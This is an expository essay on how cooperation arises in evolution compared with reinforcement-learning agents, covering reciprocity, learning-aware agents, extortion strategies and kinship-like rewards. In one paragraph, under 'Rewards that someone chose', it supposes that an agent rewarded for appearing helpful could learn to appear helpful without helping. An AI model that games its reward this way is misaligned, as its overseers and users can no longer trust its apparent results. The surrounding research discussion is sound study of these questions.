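A population can contain unconditional cooperators, defectors and several kinds of reciprocator at once, whereas a single network has one policy. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that a policy-gradient agent can be seen as a population in which each member always plays a single action. That works for the mathematics of a one-shot game, but members that always play the same action can't reciprocate, and reciprocity is important once players meet again.

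A population in which everyone cooperates at random half the time has the same average cooperation rate as one in which half the members always cooperate and half always defect. But a partner's last move helps predict the next one only in the second population. There, one move is enough to predict all the others, so remembering it is useful.

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, show how much this can matter. Their agents learn by policy gradient and keep a partner only if both cooperated in the last round. Otherwise the agent gets a random new partner. Over two rounds, the advantage of cooperating is

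b × (variance in how often agents cooperate) − 2c,

where b and c are the benefit and cost of cooperation. With b = 3 and c = 0.1, the values in their simulations, the advantage is −0.2 if every agent cooperates half the time. If half always cooperate and half never do, the variance is 0.25 and the advantage is 0.55. Keeping a cooperative partner is valuable only if a replacement would probably be worse.

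Some of this variety can come from training itself. In simulations that started with identical agents, a higher learning rate made the agents diverge more through random experiences, and a cooperative cluster could then form. But agents that all run on the same weights can't diverge in this way. Reinforcement learning can also reduce variety within a single language model by driving it towards a narrow set of responses, according to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025).

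The argument that cooperation rewards memory and judgement is weaker when training partners lack variety. In McNally and colleagues' simulations, extra nodes were useful because partners differed and the mixture kept changing. An agent that trains only with copies of itself may never need to tell a reciprocator from a cheat, and might do badly when it later meets a cheat. Training separate networks together reduces this problem, provided they don't all converge on the same policy.

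### No charge for neurons

Every model of brain evolution described so far includes some penalty for a larger brain. Training usually has none, because developers choose a network's size in advance. Gradient updates then change the strength of its connections but don't add or remove neurons. An unused neuron doesn't lower the agent's reward, and an agent that would benefit from more neurons can't grow them. Social pressure in training might lead an agent to use its fixed network better, but training has no direct counterpart of selection for a bigger brain. The central claim of the social brain hypothesis, that group life enlarges brains, therefore can't apply to trained agents in its original form, though the broader claim that social demands produce more advanced cognition may still apply.

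Two conclusions about cooperation also depend on the penalty. One is González-Forero and Gardner's result that cooperation shrinks the brain, because relying on a partner's skills saves energy. A trained agent saves no energy by having a smaller network. It might still learn less if its partners do the work, but only because it gets less reward for learning.

The cycle of rising and collapsing cooperation in McNally and colleagues' simulations depends partly on the penalty for nodes. Without it, unconditional cooperators would have no advantage over reciprocators. Cooperation could still decay, because an agent that never meets a defector gets no training in how to respond to one.

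A designer can penalise an agent for thinking. Jha and colleagues penalised the text that their agents generated. This penalty resembles the energy an animal uses to think more than the energy it needs just to have a brain. An agent can respond by writing less, but its network stays the same size.

### Rewards that someone chose

Fitness follows from how organisms survive and reproduce, and nobody sets it, whereas a designer can reward an agent for anything that can be computed. Bouteiller and colleagues accordingly use "fitness" in their simulations to mean how well an agent achieves an arbitrary objective.

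The evolutionary conclusion that cooperation among unrelated individuals needs something like reciprocity or reputation applies less strongly to trained agents, because a designer who controls all of them can make them share rewards. In the donation game, for example, sharing rewards removes the dilemma even if the agents have no memory and never meet again.

Often no single designer sets the rewards for all the agents. If two companies each train an agent to get the best deal for their own customers, neither has a reason to reward its agent for the other side's gains, so the agents face a social dilemma. The evolutionary mechanisms for cooperation are more relevant in this case, because the agents' interests are separate in much the same way as those of unrelated animals.

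A designed reward can also fail to capture what the designer wanted. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, note that reinforcement learning tends to produce agents that score well without doing the task as intended, a problem known as reward hacking. An agent rewarded for appearing helpful to its partners might learn to appear helpful without helping. Animals also mislead one another about cooperation, but their fitness depends on actual results, such as the food they get from a hunt, and not on an evaluator's judgment of whether the hunt succeeded.

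### What language models inherit

Evolutionary models usually have to explain how cooperation begins among individuals that don't cooperate. A language model has a different starting point because, before any reinforcement learning, developers train it to predict an enormous amount of human text. That text contains promises, apologies, bargains, grudges and advice about whom to trust. The model can reproduce much of this behaviour even though it has no ancestors that lived in groups or benefited from cooperating.

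Rare cooperation may therefore hardly be a problem. If a model already cooperates half the time, the factor that slowed learning rises from 0.02 to 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Human text also contains plenty of cheating, so the model learns how to exploit its partners too.

Some researchers think of a pretrained model as a mixture of characters or policies, and of later training as a choice among them. Barzdukas and colleagues built a small example by training a language model on transcripts from two characters. "Alice" correctly answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The model initially gave each name about half the time. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on A questions alone, and the model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent, but on B questions it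 fell from 40 per cent to zero, although the questions differed only in their label.

The model learned to refuse B questions, without being rewarded for it, because the refusals belonged to the character that did well on A questions. Training on a competitive task might likewise favour an inherited character that is good at the task, whether that character happens to be ruthless or fair. Barzdukas and colleagues built the two characters into their model, so the experiment shows that training can work this way, not that it usually does.

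The paper also proves that if one of two policies with equally high rewards starts out twice as common as the other, it stays twice as common under the replicator equation, but its lead grows under the ordinary gradient. If a cooperative and an exploitative habit score equally well in training, the one more common in the model beforehand would become even more common, at least in this simplified setting.

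Because of this inheritance, a language model can cooperate without the conditions that would make cooperation evolve, so researchers can't infer those conditions from seeing it cooperate. Social skill in a language model is also poor evidence that interacting with other agents produced the skill. To show that it did, researchers would have to compare the model with one that had the same pretraining but no social training, or use agents that had never learned from human text.

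### Training that is closer to evolution

Developers can bring back some of the missing features, for example by training networks through random variation, as McNally and colleagues did. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) studied the simplest case, in which a program makes a small random change to every weight of a single network and tends to keep changes that reduce its errors. They proved that, averaged over many runs, this is equivalent to gradient descent when the changes are very small. So using mutations instead of calculated gradients makes less difference than it might seem. The proof doesn't cover competing populations or networks that gain and lose neurons, the features that mattered most in McNally and colleagues' simulations.

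Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies, a related method, on language models with up to 8 billion parameters. At each step they tested 30 randomly altered versions of a model, scored each version's complete answers, and moved the original towards the alterations that scored well. On an arithmetic puzzle, one model's accuracy rose from 10 to 60.5 per cent, compared with 32.5 per cent for the best reinforcement learning method they tried.

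This method again scores each version by its whole outcome, but it doesn't preserve variety, because the 30 versions are combined into one model before the next step. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) adds that the method can improve a model even when the altered versions perform worse, because the differences among them still indicate which direction is better. In nature, a generation of less fit offspring would be a setback. Despite its name, the method is closer to gradient training than to a population of competing animals.

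Population-based training trains several policies at once, typically replacing weak ones with altered copies of strong ones. A developer can also keep older policies in a league, so that new ones face a range of opponents. This restores much of the variety that rewards memory and judgement. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares the aim of such a league to evolutionary stability, where no new policy can invade. But a stable league needn't be cooperative. In a one-shot donation game, for instance, a league of defectors is stable.

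A slower kind of selection takes place after training. Developers build on some models and abandon others, and users decide which ones to run. Popular models run in many more copies and may influence the next generation, so this process has variation, a form of inheritance and differences in success. Size is a disadvantage, since larger models are more expensive to run. If users preferred agents that deal well with others, and would pay for the larger networks this required, the process would fairly closely resemble social selection for bigger brains.

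Users mostly judge an agent by what it does for them. They might reward it for cooperating if that gets them better results, or for exploiting other people's agents if they never see the harm. The comparison with evolution is also loose because developers can copy a rival's idea, redesign a model from scratch or withdraw it after one bad incident, whereas natural selection can only work with existing variants.

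## Can learning agents cooperate through repeated interaction?

Selection and gradient training both lead to defection when players meet only once. If they are likely to meet again, a player who defects may lose the partner's cooperation in later rounds, so cooperating can be better for the player in the long run. More than forty years ago, biologists worked out when this kind of cooperation, called direct reciprocity, is stable. Almost the same condition applies to learning agents, but two agents can satisfy it and still defect indefinitely, because they also have to discover strategies that make cooperation worthwhile.

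### The chance of another round

Axelrod and Hamilton, in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981), studied players who have a fixed probability, w, of meeting for another round. Suppose a player's partner uses tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the player's last move. In the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, a player who always cooperates gets 4 a round. The game lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, so the expected total is 4/(1 − w). A player who always defects gets 5 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is better if

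4/(1 − w) > 5,

which means w above 0.2. In general, the chance of meeting again has to exceed c/b.

Axelrod and Hamilton asked whether a strategy does well against many others, whether it resists invasion once common, and whether it can get started among defectors. According to the Ford School's *Robert Axelrod on the evolution of cooperation*, they found that tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable. Its reputation for doing well against many opponents comes largely from Axelrod's 1980 computer tournament. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* notes that only 14 strategies took part and that entrants had seen preliminary results.

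Tit-for-tat copes badly with mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns exploiting each other from then on, and their average payoff falls from 4 to 2 a round. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from the same accident in two rounds, because both players defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, found that it did unexpectedly well in simulations with mutation and selection. However, against a constant defector it cooperates every second round and loses 1 each time.

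### When a learner's strategy is stable

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derived similar conditions for agents that learn from their own rewards. They mainly analysed Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table instead of adjusting a policy directly. Each entry estimates the total discounted reward from taking a particular action in a particular situation and then acting as well as possible. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability, ε, it chooses at random to explore.

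In the repeated donation game, Geng and colleagues' agents see only what both players did in the last round. A strategy specifies an action for each of four situations: both cooperated, both defected, only the agent cooperated, or only the partner did. Geng and colleagues prove that a pair of strategies is stable if, in every situation, the prescribed action brings a strictly higher discounted return than the alternative. Small errors in the agents' estimates of these returns then gradually disappear. The same test works for actor-critic learning, a policy gradient method that also estimates how valuable each action is.

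Take two agents that both play win-stay, lose-shift and have just cooperated. An agent that cooperates again gets 4 now and 4 in the next round. If it defects, it gets 5 now and 0 in the next round, when both defect, and then both return to cooperation. Only those two rounds differ, so cooperating is better if

4 + 4γ > 5,

which means gamma above 0.25. Grim trigger cooperates only if both players cooperated in the last round, so one defection ends cooperation for good unless random moves restore it. A defector gains 1 once and loses 4 in every later round, and cooperating is better if gamma is above 0.2, the same threshold as for w.

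| Strategy used by both agents | Stable if exploration is very rare | With b = 5, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Always | Any gamma |
| Grim trigger | γ > c/b | γ > 0.20 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | γ > c/(b − c) | γ > 0.25 |
| Tit-for-tat | Never | Never |
| Always cooperate | Never | Never |

Win-stay, lose-shift needs a higher gamma because its punishment lasts only one round. If b is at most twice c, one round is too little to make the strategy stable at any gamma below 1.

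Gamma plays the same role in these conditions as w does in Axelrod and Hamilton's, but a developer chooses gamma, whereas w depends on how often the players meet. If both apply, the weight on the next round's reward is their product. An agent with a gamma of 0.9 and a 20 per cent chance of meeting its partner again should give that reward a weight of only 0.18, which is too little to sustain cooperation in this game. Even a far-sighted agent can therefore defect against partners it is unlikely to meet again.

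Tit-for-tat fails the learners' test although it is evolutionarily stable. Against a tit-for-tat partner, cooperating loses an agent 1 now and gains it 5 in the next round, whatever happened before. If gamma is above 0.2, the agent does best by cooperating even after its partner defects, when tit-for-tat would retaliate. It therefore learns to cooperate unconditionally, and its partner can then learn to exploit it. If gamma is below 0.2, the agent learns always to defect. The evolutionary test is easier to pass because it compares whole strategies. In a population of tit-for-tat players who make no mistakes, an unconditional cooperator earns the same as everyone else, so it has no advantage over them.

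Exploration makes grim trigger fragile. If ε is 0.01, each agent makes the wrong move by chance in 0.5 per cent of rounds, so cooperation between two grim-trigger agents breaks down after about 100 rounds on average. It restarts by chance only when both cooperate in the same round, which happens about once in 40,000 rounds.

A very patient agent can also gain by abandoning grim trigger. After a breakdown, it can deliberately cooperate, which lowers its payoff by 1, in case its partner cooperates by chance. The probability of that is only 0.005, but if it happens, cooperation would last about 200 rounds, until the partner's next random defection, and raise the agent's payoff by about 4 a round. The expected gain is roughly 0.005 × 800 = 4. By Geng and colleagues' formula, grim trigger is stable at this exploration rate only if gamma is between about 0.20 and 0.985. Win-stay, lose-shift has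 no upper limit, and its lower limit barely changes.

### Getting out of defection

Always defecting is stable at any gamma, so agents may not reach a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists. An agent that tries cooperating with a partner that always defects loses 1 and gets nothing back.

Geng and colleagues nevertheless found that simulated agents whose tables initially favoured defection in every situation moved to win-stay, lose-shift. They set gamma at 0.999 and averaged the results over 100 runs. The agents had many early chances to try cooperating because they began by choosing entirely at random and explored less as training went on.

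Random variation in learning probably explains much of the escape. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) first removed this variation by updating each agent with exact averages instead of sampled rewards. Agents then reached win-stay, lose-shift from at most 40 to 50 per cent of random starting points, and only if they learned slowly and explored little. With sampled rewards, the figure rose above 80 per cent. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that random variation dislodges agents from grim trigger and constant defection more easily than from win-stay, lose-shift.

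The amount of variation depends partly on batch size, the number of rounds from which an agent calculates each update. Geng and colleagues show that the noise in updates shrinks with the square root of batch size, so quadrupling the batch size halves the noise. In their simulations, smaller batches moved agents from defection to cooperation faster. But they tested this in a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is stable even if the players meet only once.

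The effect is less clear in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where Barfuss and Meylahn varied batch size and found no consistent pattern. With suitable learning and exploration rates, intermediate batches of 3,000 to 5,000 rounds produced high cooperation quickly. Noise can also disrupt cooperation that agents have already learned, so there is no reason to expect the smallest batch to be best.

Agents can also cooperate only because they have not learned to defect. In a one-shot donation game, Geng and colleagues found that two learners who start with the same overoptimistic reward estimates can keep cooperating most of the time. An agent that rarely defects seldom updates its estimate for defection. When that estimate rises above the one for cooperation, both agents switch to defecting, their rewards fall, and the estimate quickly drops again. With b = 5 and c = 1, this sustained cooperation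 disappears if the exploration rate ε exceeds about 0.55. Cooperation is therefore weak evidence that cooperating is in the agents' interest, and a researcher should check whether it persists when they explore more.

### Why naive learners usually defect

Barfuss and Meylahn note that researchers disagree about whether independent learners cooperate without special methods. Their own agents learned to cooperate, but needed 100,000 to a million rounds even with only four situations to learn about. Neural-network agents trained by policy gradient usually end up defecting.

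Such agents are naive in the sense that they treat a partner as a fixed part of the environment, although the partner is learning too. Let s be how much more likely the partner is to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after it defects. If the partner responds only to the agent's last move, cooperating once changes the agent's discounted reward by

5γs − 1.

With gamma at 0.9, this is positive only if s is above about 0.22. A tit-for-tat partner has an s of 1, but an untrained network hardly responds to what the agent does, so its s is close to 0. Both agents therefore learn to defect before either learns to reciprocate. Once both defect, reciprocating brings no benefit because there is almost no cooperation to reciprocate.

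Q-learners have a better chance of returning to cooperation because they keep trying the rarer action at a fixed rate. With an ordinary policy gradient, the less often an agent cooperates, the more slowly it can learn to cooperate again.

### Shaping a partner's learning

In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA. A naive agent estimates how its reward would change if it altered its policy while its partner's policy stayed fixed. A LOLA agent assumes its partner will respond with one or more learning steps, and estimates its reward after those steps.

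This gives an agent a reason to reciprocate that a naive learner ignores. If the agent raises its own s from 0.1 to 0.4, with gamma at 0.9, its partner's benefit from cooperating rises from −0.55 to 0.8, so the partner starts learning to cooperate instead of defect. The agent then gains 5 each time the partner cooperates.

An agent that can shape its partner's learning can also exploit it. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described extortion strategies, which make cooperation the partner's best option while keeping most of the benefit. Suppose cooperating takes 1 point from the cooperator and gives the other player 5. An extortioner could cooperate 60 per cent of the time after its partner cooperates and never after it defects. A partner that always cooperates then gets 0.6 × 5 − 1 = 2 points a round, more than the 0 it would get by always defecting, while the extortioner gets 5 −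 0.6 = 4.4.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains how the ability to extort can lead to cooperation. Its donation game used b = 2 and c = 1, which is a hard case because win-stay, lose-shift can't be stable for Geng and colleagues' learners at that ratio. In simulations where agents could calculate their expected rewards exactly, learning-aware agents learned to extort naive ones, even if they began by always defecting. When two agents that had learned to extort then trained against each other, both became cooperative.

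The 60 per cent example shows why. If two such extortioners meet, each cooperates less often than the other just did, and cooperation dies out. But either would get 2 a round by always cooperating, so each gives the other the same incentive to cooperate more that it would give a naive learner.

Groups that contained both naive and learning-aware agents learned to cooperate, but groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting. Meulemans and colleagues attribute the defection to a lack of visible learning. If an agent's partners don't change while it is observing them, the agent can't discover that its behaviour affects what they learn.

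They use the same idea to explain LOLA's success. A LOLA agent models its partner as a naive learner that starts from the partner's real policy. If the agent simulates only a few learning steps, the simulated partner still resembles the real one, which is also trying to shape the agent, and the two cooperate. If it simulates many steps, it adapts to a naive learner that no longer resembles the real partner. Both agents then try to extort each other and get little reward.

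LOLA also needs access to the partner's parameters, which a competitor is unlikely to provide. Meulemans and colleagues' method, COALA-PG, learns from observed behaviour instead. An agent plays a long series of games with a naive learner, which updates its weights between games. The agent remembers the whole series and updates its own weights only at the end, so the method can credit an early action for its effect on the partner's later behaviour. Agents trained in mixed groups cooperated with one another and extorted naive learners, without being told which kind of partner they faced.

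### Varied partners instead of naive ones

This method still depends on a designer who decides which agents learn quickly and which learn slowly. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked whether ordinary training could produce the same effect if the partners were varied enough. Their agents were small recurrent networks, which carry information from one round to the next. The agents played 100-round games with b = 2 and c = 1.

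Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a random fixed strategy. A fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents were not told who their partner was, so they had to work it out from its moves. Weis and colleagues tried a standard actor-critic method and a method that trained a network to predict the course of a game and used its predictions to choose better moves. Agents trained by either method learned to cooperate with each other.

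To find out why, the researchers trained agents in separate stages:

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its partner during a game and adjust its play accordingly. This is in-context learning, meaning that the agent adapts to what it has seen in the current episode while its weights stay the same.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, because its partner adapted to whatever treatment it received.
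3. They trained two extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within a game, and the weight updates then reinforced the change.

An agent that adapts during a game can therefore replace a naive learner. In the mixed pool, every agent plays both roles because it adapts quickly within a game and learns slowly through weight updates.

Defection returned if the researchers removed the fixed strategies. It also returned if they kept them but told each agent which fixed strategy it faced, or that its partner was a learner. The extra information has this effect because an agent that knows its partner is a learner can develop a separate way of playing against learners, which the fixed strategies don't affect. It no longer has to watch how its partner behaves, so its partner gains nothing by trying to influence it.

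These comparisons support the explanation more strongly for the actor-critic agents than for the prediction-based agents. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, they also changed the games on which they had pretrained the prediction-based agents, which could partly explain those agents' loss of cooperation. For the actor-critic agents, they changed only the partners. But in the third stage, some pairs of actor-critic agents moved towards cooperation and later returned to defection. The mechanism seems real, but the training doesn't guarantee cooperation.

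### Evolved memory and trained memory

The networks in McNally and colleagues' evolutionary simulation also benefited from remembering what their partners did, because those partners differed from one another. Both studies suggest that when partners vary, agents benefit from working out who they are dealing with, and that cooperation can depend on this ability.

In the evolving populations, mutation and selection produced the variety of strategies, but selection could also remove it when unconditional cooperators spread. Weis and colleagues' fixed strategies stayed in the pool however badly they scored, so the agents always had a reason to keep checking their partners. A developer can maintain this kind of variety indefinitely by protecting useful strategies that score badly, which natural selection cannot do.

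The evolved networks could also grow, whereas the trained ones had a fixed size. Weis and colleagues' result is therefore evidence that an agent can learn to infer its partners' strategies by training with varied partners, but it is not evidence that varied partners would favour a larger network.

Evolution and training differ most in what happens to extortion. The Scientist's *A Twist in Evolutionary Game Theory* (2013) reports a study in which a selfish strategy of the kind Press and Dyson described failed over time in an evolving population. In the 60 per cent example, extortioners beat other players individually but earn nothing from each other, while a pair of reliable reciprocators earns 4 each a round. As extortion spreads, extortioners meet each other more often and fall behind. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) describes the general pattern,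 in which strategies that never let a partner come out ahead do well in head-to-head matches, while generous ones do well in large populations. Selection removes extortioners by giving them fewer offspring, whereas in training the same agents remain and learn to behave differently.

How much these agents learn to cooperate depends on how their partners behave. Weis and colleagues' agents defected heavily against fixed partners that didn't behave somewhat like tit-for-tat, and were rewarded for doing so. If the random partners had responded only to the agent's last move, cooperating would have been the better strategy against about one in eight of them. Direct reciprocity gives an agent no reason to cooperate with a partner who always cooperates or can't retaliate. Developers who want agents to treat such partners well would have to reward that separately.

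### Beyond two-move games

Matrix games leave out much of what makes cooperation difficult in other settings. Each player has two moves and immediately sees which one the other chose. In a shared workplace or a market, helping may take many steps, and an agent may be unable to tell whether its partner is cheating or just slow.

Meulemans and colleagues tested their method in a somewhat richer game called CleanUp-lite. Two players collect apples, which grow faster when a nearby river is clean. A player can't harvest while cleaning, so each player does better if the other cleans. A player can also "zap" its opponent, which freezes the opponent for a while.

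Agents trained with COALA-PG shared the cleaning more fairly, zapped each other less and earned more than agents trained with the earlier methods tested. They still exploited naive partners by getting them to do more of the cleaning, but the naive partners earned more with them than with the other agents because the river was cleaner and there was less zapping.

This is encouraging evidence that shaping can work when cooperation requires a sequence of actions. But CleanUp-lite is a simplified two-player game. Naive agents would also have learned it too slowly from scratch, so the researchers had to treat them differently than in the matrix game. Weis and colleagues tested their simpler training only in the prisoner's dilemma.

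Some richer settings could make cooperation easier. Geng and colleagues analysed a donation game in which any defection degrades a shared resource and mutual cooperation restores it. With c = 1 and a benefit of 5 when the resource is healthy and 2 when it is degraded, cooperating in both conditions is stable if gamma is above 1/(5 − 2), or about 0.33. Agents don't need to remember what their partner did, because the state of the resource gives them enough reason to cooperate.

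Larger groups make it harder, since each member has less influence on what happens next. In a group version, Geng and colleagues multiplied the members' contributions by 2.8 when the resource was healthy and 1.2 when it was degraded, then shared the result equally. Each defector made degradation more likely, and recovery required everyone to cooperate. With gamma close to 1, full cooperation is stable only if the group has fewer than about

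2.8 + (2.8 − 1.2) = 4.4

members, which limits it to four.

A known ending can also undermine cooperation. Weis and colleagues' games always lasted 100 rounds, and in the last round there is no future cooperation to lose. Two agents that could count the rounds would both defect in round 100. Round 99 would then have no effect on round 100, so they would have reason to defect there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Weis and colleagues say that 100 rounds are enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end, but a more capable network might learn to exploit the ending. Similarly, agents in Meulemans and colleagues' matrix game encouraged naive partners to cooperate early in a series and exploited them towards the end.

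Weis and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to large pretrained models, which already adapt to the text they are given and have learned from varied examples of behaviour. Their own networks were trained only on the prisoner's dilemma, so this remains a conjecture. A language-model agent might be able to identify its partner as another AI agent from the start, for instance because both work through a service built for such agents. In the experiment, being able to identify a partner as a learner was enough to bring back defection. Cooperative habits learned from human text may make a language model less vulnerable to this.

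## Is there anything like kinship among trained agents?

Relatives can cooperate even if they will never meet again. An animal that feeds its sister has less food for itself, but the sister may carry the same gene for feeding sisters, so the gene can spread through her offspring. She doesn't have to return the favour. Trained agents could have something like kinship in three ways. Designers can reward an agent for other agents' payoffs, several agents can run on the same network weights, and researchers can let networks reproduce with mutation, so that they have real ancestors.

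### Hamilton's rule

In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton worked out when selection favours altruism, which is behaviour that lowers the actor's fitness and raises someone else's. An altruistic trait spreads if

r × b > c,

where c is the fitness the actor loses, b is the fitness the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. With b = 5 and c = 1, r has to be above 0.2. Full siblings have an r of 0.5, so helping a sibling counts as 2.5 and is worth the loss of 1. First cousins have an r of 0.125, so helping a cousin counts as only about 0.6.

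Relatedness is measured against the population average. Krupp and Maciejewski (2022), in *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice*, give a common definition:

r = (Q − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄).

Here Q is the probability that the recipient carries the same version of the gene as the actor, and Q̄ is that probability for a random member of the population. Suppose half the population carries a gene for helping. A carrier's sibling has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the same copy, and otherwise has the average 50 per cent chance of carrying the gene. Q is therefore 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75, and r is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. For a random partner r is zero, even though half of them carry the gene, because helping random partners benefits carriers and non-carriers equally while only carriers lose fitness by helping.

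Animals can direct help to relatives by recognising them (kin recognition). They can also help whoever is nearby if offspring settle close to where they were born (limited dispersal), because neighbours then tend to be kin. But limited dispersal also makes relatives compete for the same food and space. In one of Krupp and Maciejewski's examples, the recipient and all the neighbours have a 0.8 chance of sharing the actor's gene. Whatever the recipient gains, equally related neighbours lose, so altruism can't evolve. If the recipient instead moves away and competes with strangers, altruism can evolve even when the actor loses up to four times as much as the recipient gains.

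*The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that relatedness (r) can be positive even without family ties because of "greenbeard" mechanisms, in which a gene gives its carriers a recognisable mark and makes them help others with the mark. So trained agents could have relatedness without having parents.

### Rewards based on similarity

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave each of 64 agents a label made of six "genes" with two variants each, so that every possible label occurred once. The similarity of two agents, h, was the share of genes on which their labels matched. Each agent's reward was its own payoff plus h times its partner's payoff. The researchers call this an inclusive reward, after inclusive fitness, the biological term for counting effects on relatives in proportion to relatedness.

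Each agent played one-round prisoner's dilemmas against every agent in the population, including itself. It used Q-learning, with separate estimates for each opponent. It could therefore tell opponents apart, but it couldn't see their labels or remember what they had done. Its discount factor was zero, which ruled out cooperating for the sake of later rounds.

The agents learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity was above c/b and to defect against the rest. Without the inclusive reward, they all defected. With b = 5 and c = 1, cooperating changes an agent's reward by

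5h − 1,

which is about −0.17 if one gene matches and 0.67 if two do. Two shared genes out of six are therefore enough.

This reward can also produce relationships that are impossible in ordinary teams, where a teammate's teammate is always a teammate. An agent labelled 000111 shares three genes with 000000 and three with 111111, so it cooperates with both, even though those two share no genes and defect against each other.

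### Similarity without relatedness

Raw similarity isn't the r in Hamilton's rule, because two random labels already match on half of their genes. Subtracting that average gives r = (h − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 2h − 1. An opponent that shares two genes of six is less similar than average, so its r is negative, and helping it would make the actor's genes rarer in an evolving population. With b = 5 and c = 1, the two measures compare as follows:

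| Matching genes | Agents | Similarity (h) | 5h − 1 | Relatedness (r) | 5r − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −6 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.17 | −0.17 | −0.67 | −4.33 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 | −2.67 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.83 | 3.17 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Under the inclusive reward, an agent should cooperate with 57 of the 64 agents, counting itself. If relatedness is measured against the average, Hamilton's rule would favour cooperating with only 22.

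The same problem affects Rosseau and colleagues' test of limited dispersal. They placed agents in eight communities of eight and gave all agents in a community the same three-gene label. Each agent had nine connections on average and had to use one strategy for all of them. Agents cooperated more when fewer connections crossed between communities and when b was larger relative to c, which fits the biological theory. But even if connections were made without regard to community, an agent would match its neighbours on about 49 per cent of genes, so the inclusive reward would favour cooperation whenever b was more than about twice c. In an evolving population mixed that thoroughly, r would be about zero and altruism wouldn't spread however large b was.

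The labels also affect an agent's behavior only through the reward. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* points out that relatedness estimated by gene sequencing includes genes for traits other than cooperation, which can make real data appear to break the rule. In Rosseau and colleagues' experiment, no gene codes for cooperation. The agents also don't reproduce, so selection can't spread any trait.

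The agreement with Hamilton's rule therefore comes from the reward formula, since 5h − 1 is positive exactly when h is above c/b. The experiment shows that simple learners can find the behaviour this formula favours, but it is little evidence about whether kinship would emerge among agents. A designer could replace h with any number and call it something else. The one-number policy learned to cooperate with the fully shared reward, which is the case where h is 1 for everyone.

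### Sacrifice for the family

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar reward in a world where agents are born and die. At each step, an agent's reward is the sum of its similarity to every living agent, including itself. When it dies, it also gets a final reward for the relatives expected to be alive later, with those further in the future counting less. This brings training closer to natural selection, which also depends on what happens to an animal's descendants.

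In the simpler of two environments, five families, each with a single gene of its own, compete for food on a grid. Agents collect food, attack their neighbours and reproduce. During training, they first learned to survive and attacked everyone they met. They then learned to gather enough food to reproduce, which brought relatives into contact more often, and violence within families rose to its peak. Later they learned to spare relatives. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill them without fighting back, which passed half of their stored food to the killer and so kept it in the family.

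The designers did not program this form of inheritance, but they rewarded agents for having living relatives after their own death and gave each agent information about how closely related its neighbours were. The agents therefore had to learn how to treat relatives, but did not have to learn how to recognise them. Their self-sacrifice is better evidence of what agents can learn from such a reward than of how altruism begins without one.

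Engineers have also used Hamilton's rule for robots that plan their movements instead of learning them from reward. Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, define relatedness as the importance of the other robot's task divided by the importance of one's own. If the two tasks have importance 1 and 4, the robot with the minor task has a relatedness of 4 to the other, which has a relatedness of 0.25 to it. In their simulation, two robots that needed to swap places would normally have blocked each other. The altruism condition made them go round each other, and when one robot's task was less important, that robot backed up and took the longer detour.

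Butler, Certório and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism*, extended this to teams exploring dangerous areas, and tried it on small wheeled robots. In their simulations, the robots duplicated less of each other's exploration and took on risk according to their value, while covering about as much of the map. Each robot maximises

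its own utility + the sum of (other robot's value ÷ its own value) × (other robot's utility).

Multiplying this by the robot's own value gives the value-weighted total of all the utilities, which is the same for every robot. The robots therefore all have the same goal, expressed on different scales. Here Hamilton's rule is a way of writing a shared reward, and "relatedness" means priority.

### Two copies of one network

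Agents that run on the same weights look more like kin, because they are as similar as clones. Clones have an r of 1, so Hamilton's rule would favour cooperation between them whenever b is greater than c. But sharing weights doesn't by itself make training favour cooperation. That depends on whether an update accounts for how changing the weights also changes the partner's behaviour.

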